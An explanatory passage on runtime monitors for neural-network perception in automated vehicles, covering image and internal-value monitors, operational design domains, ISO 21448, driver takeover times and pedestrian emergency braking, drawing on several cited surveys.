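A monitor that checks images before they reach the network can detect sensor faults, bad weather and unusual lighting. One system in Ferreira and colleagues' survey finds water droplets in driving images. But a monitor of this kind can miss subtler problems, such as a pedestrian in winter clothes when the network was trained on summer images. Ferreira and colleagues also stress that an image's familiarity does not always indicate whether it is safe, so they would judge a monitor by how well it detects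 the network's wrong predictions.

Other monitors check the network's internal values or its outputs. They can reveal weaknesses in a particular network that can't be seen from the image alone, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layers to check, and published results conflict.

The response should also depend on speed and distance. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which detection errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. If an image is blurred, a vehicle may not need to act in a car park but may need to slow down immediately on a main road. Braking for everything a laser scanner detects would be too cautious, because the scanner alone cannot distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles.

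### Operating limits and handing over control

Developers can also decide in advance to limit a system to the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and light. These conditions are called its operational design domain. Ferreira and colleagues consider image monitors effective when this domain is clearly defined and the network is reliable within it. That reliability is hard to achieve. If a detector misses people in dark clothes on ordinary nights, an image monitor would not flag the problem because the images themselves are normal.

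ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs when no part has failed, gives developers a way to set these limits. They identify the conditions that trigger a system's weaknesses and judge the resulting risk. If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict its use or transfer control to the driver. The standard also requires them to search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. A pedestrian wearing reflective strips that make them harder for a car to detect would have been such a scenario before someone tested the strips.

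Transferring control works only if the driver has time to understand the situation. Schafhalter and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.39 to 1.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 17 metres in 1.2 seconds, before braking begins, and a driver who has been looking at a phone may take much longer to react. The warning must therefore come when visibility starts to fall, well before a pedestrian appears. Fog that thickens over several minutes leaves time for such a warning, but sudden glare at the end of a tunnel may not.

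With pedestrian automatic emergency braking, the driver is already in control, so the car has no driving task to hand over. Switching the system off in the dark would prevent some needless braking, but it would also remove a backup that sometimes works. The car could instead keep the system on and warn the driver not to rely on it.
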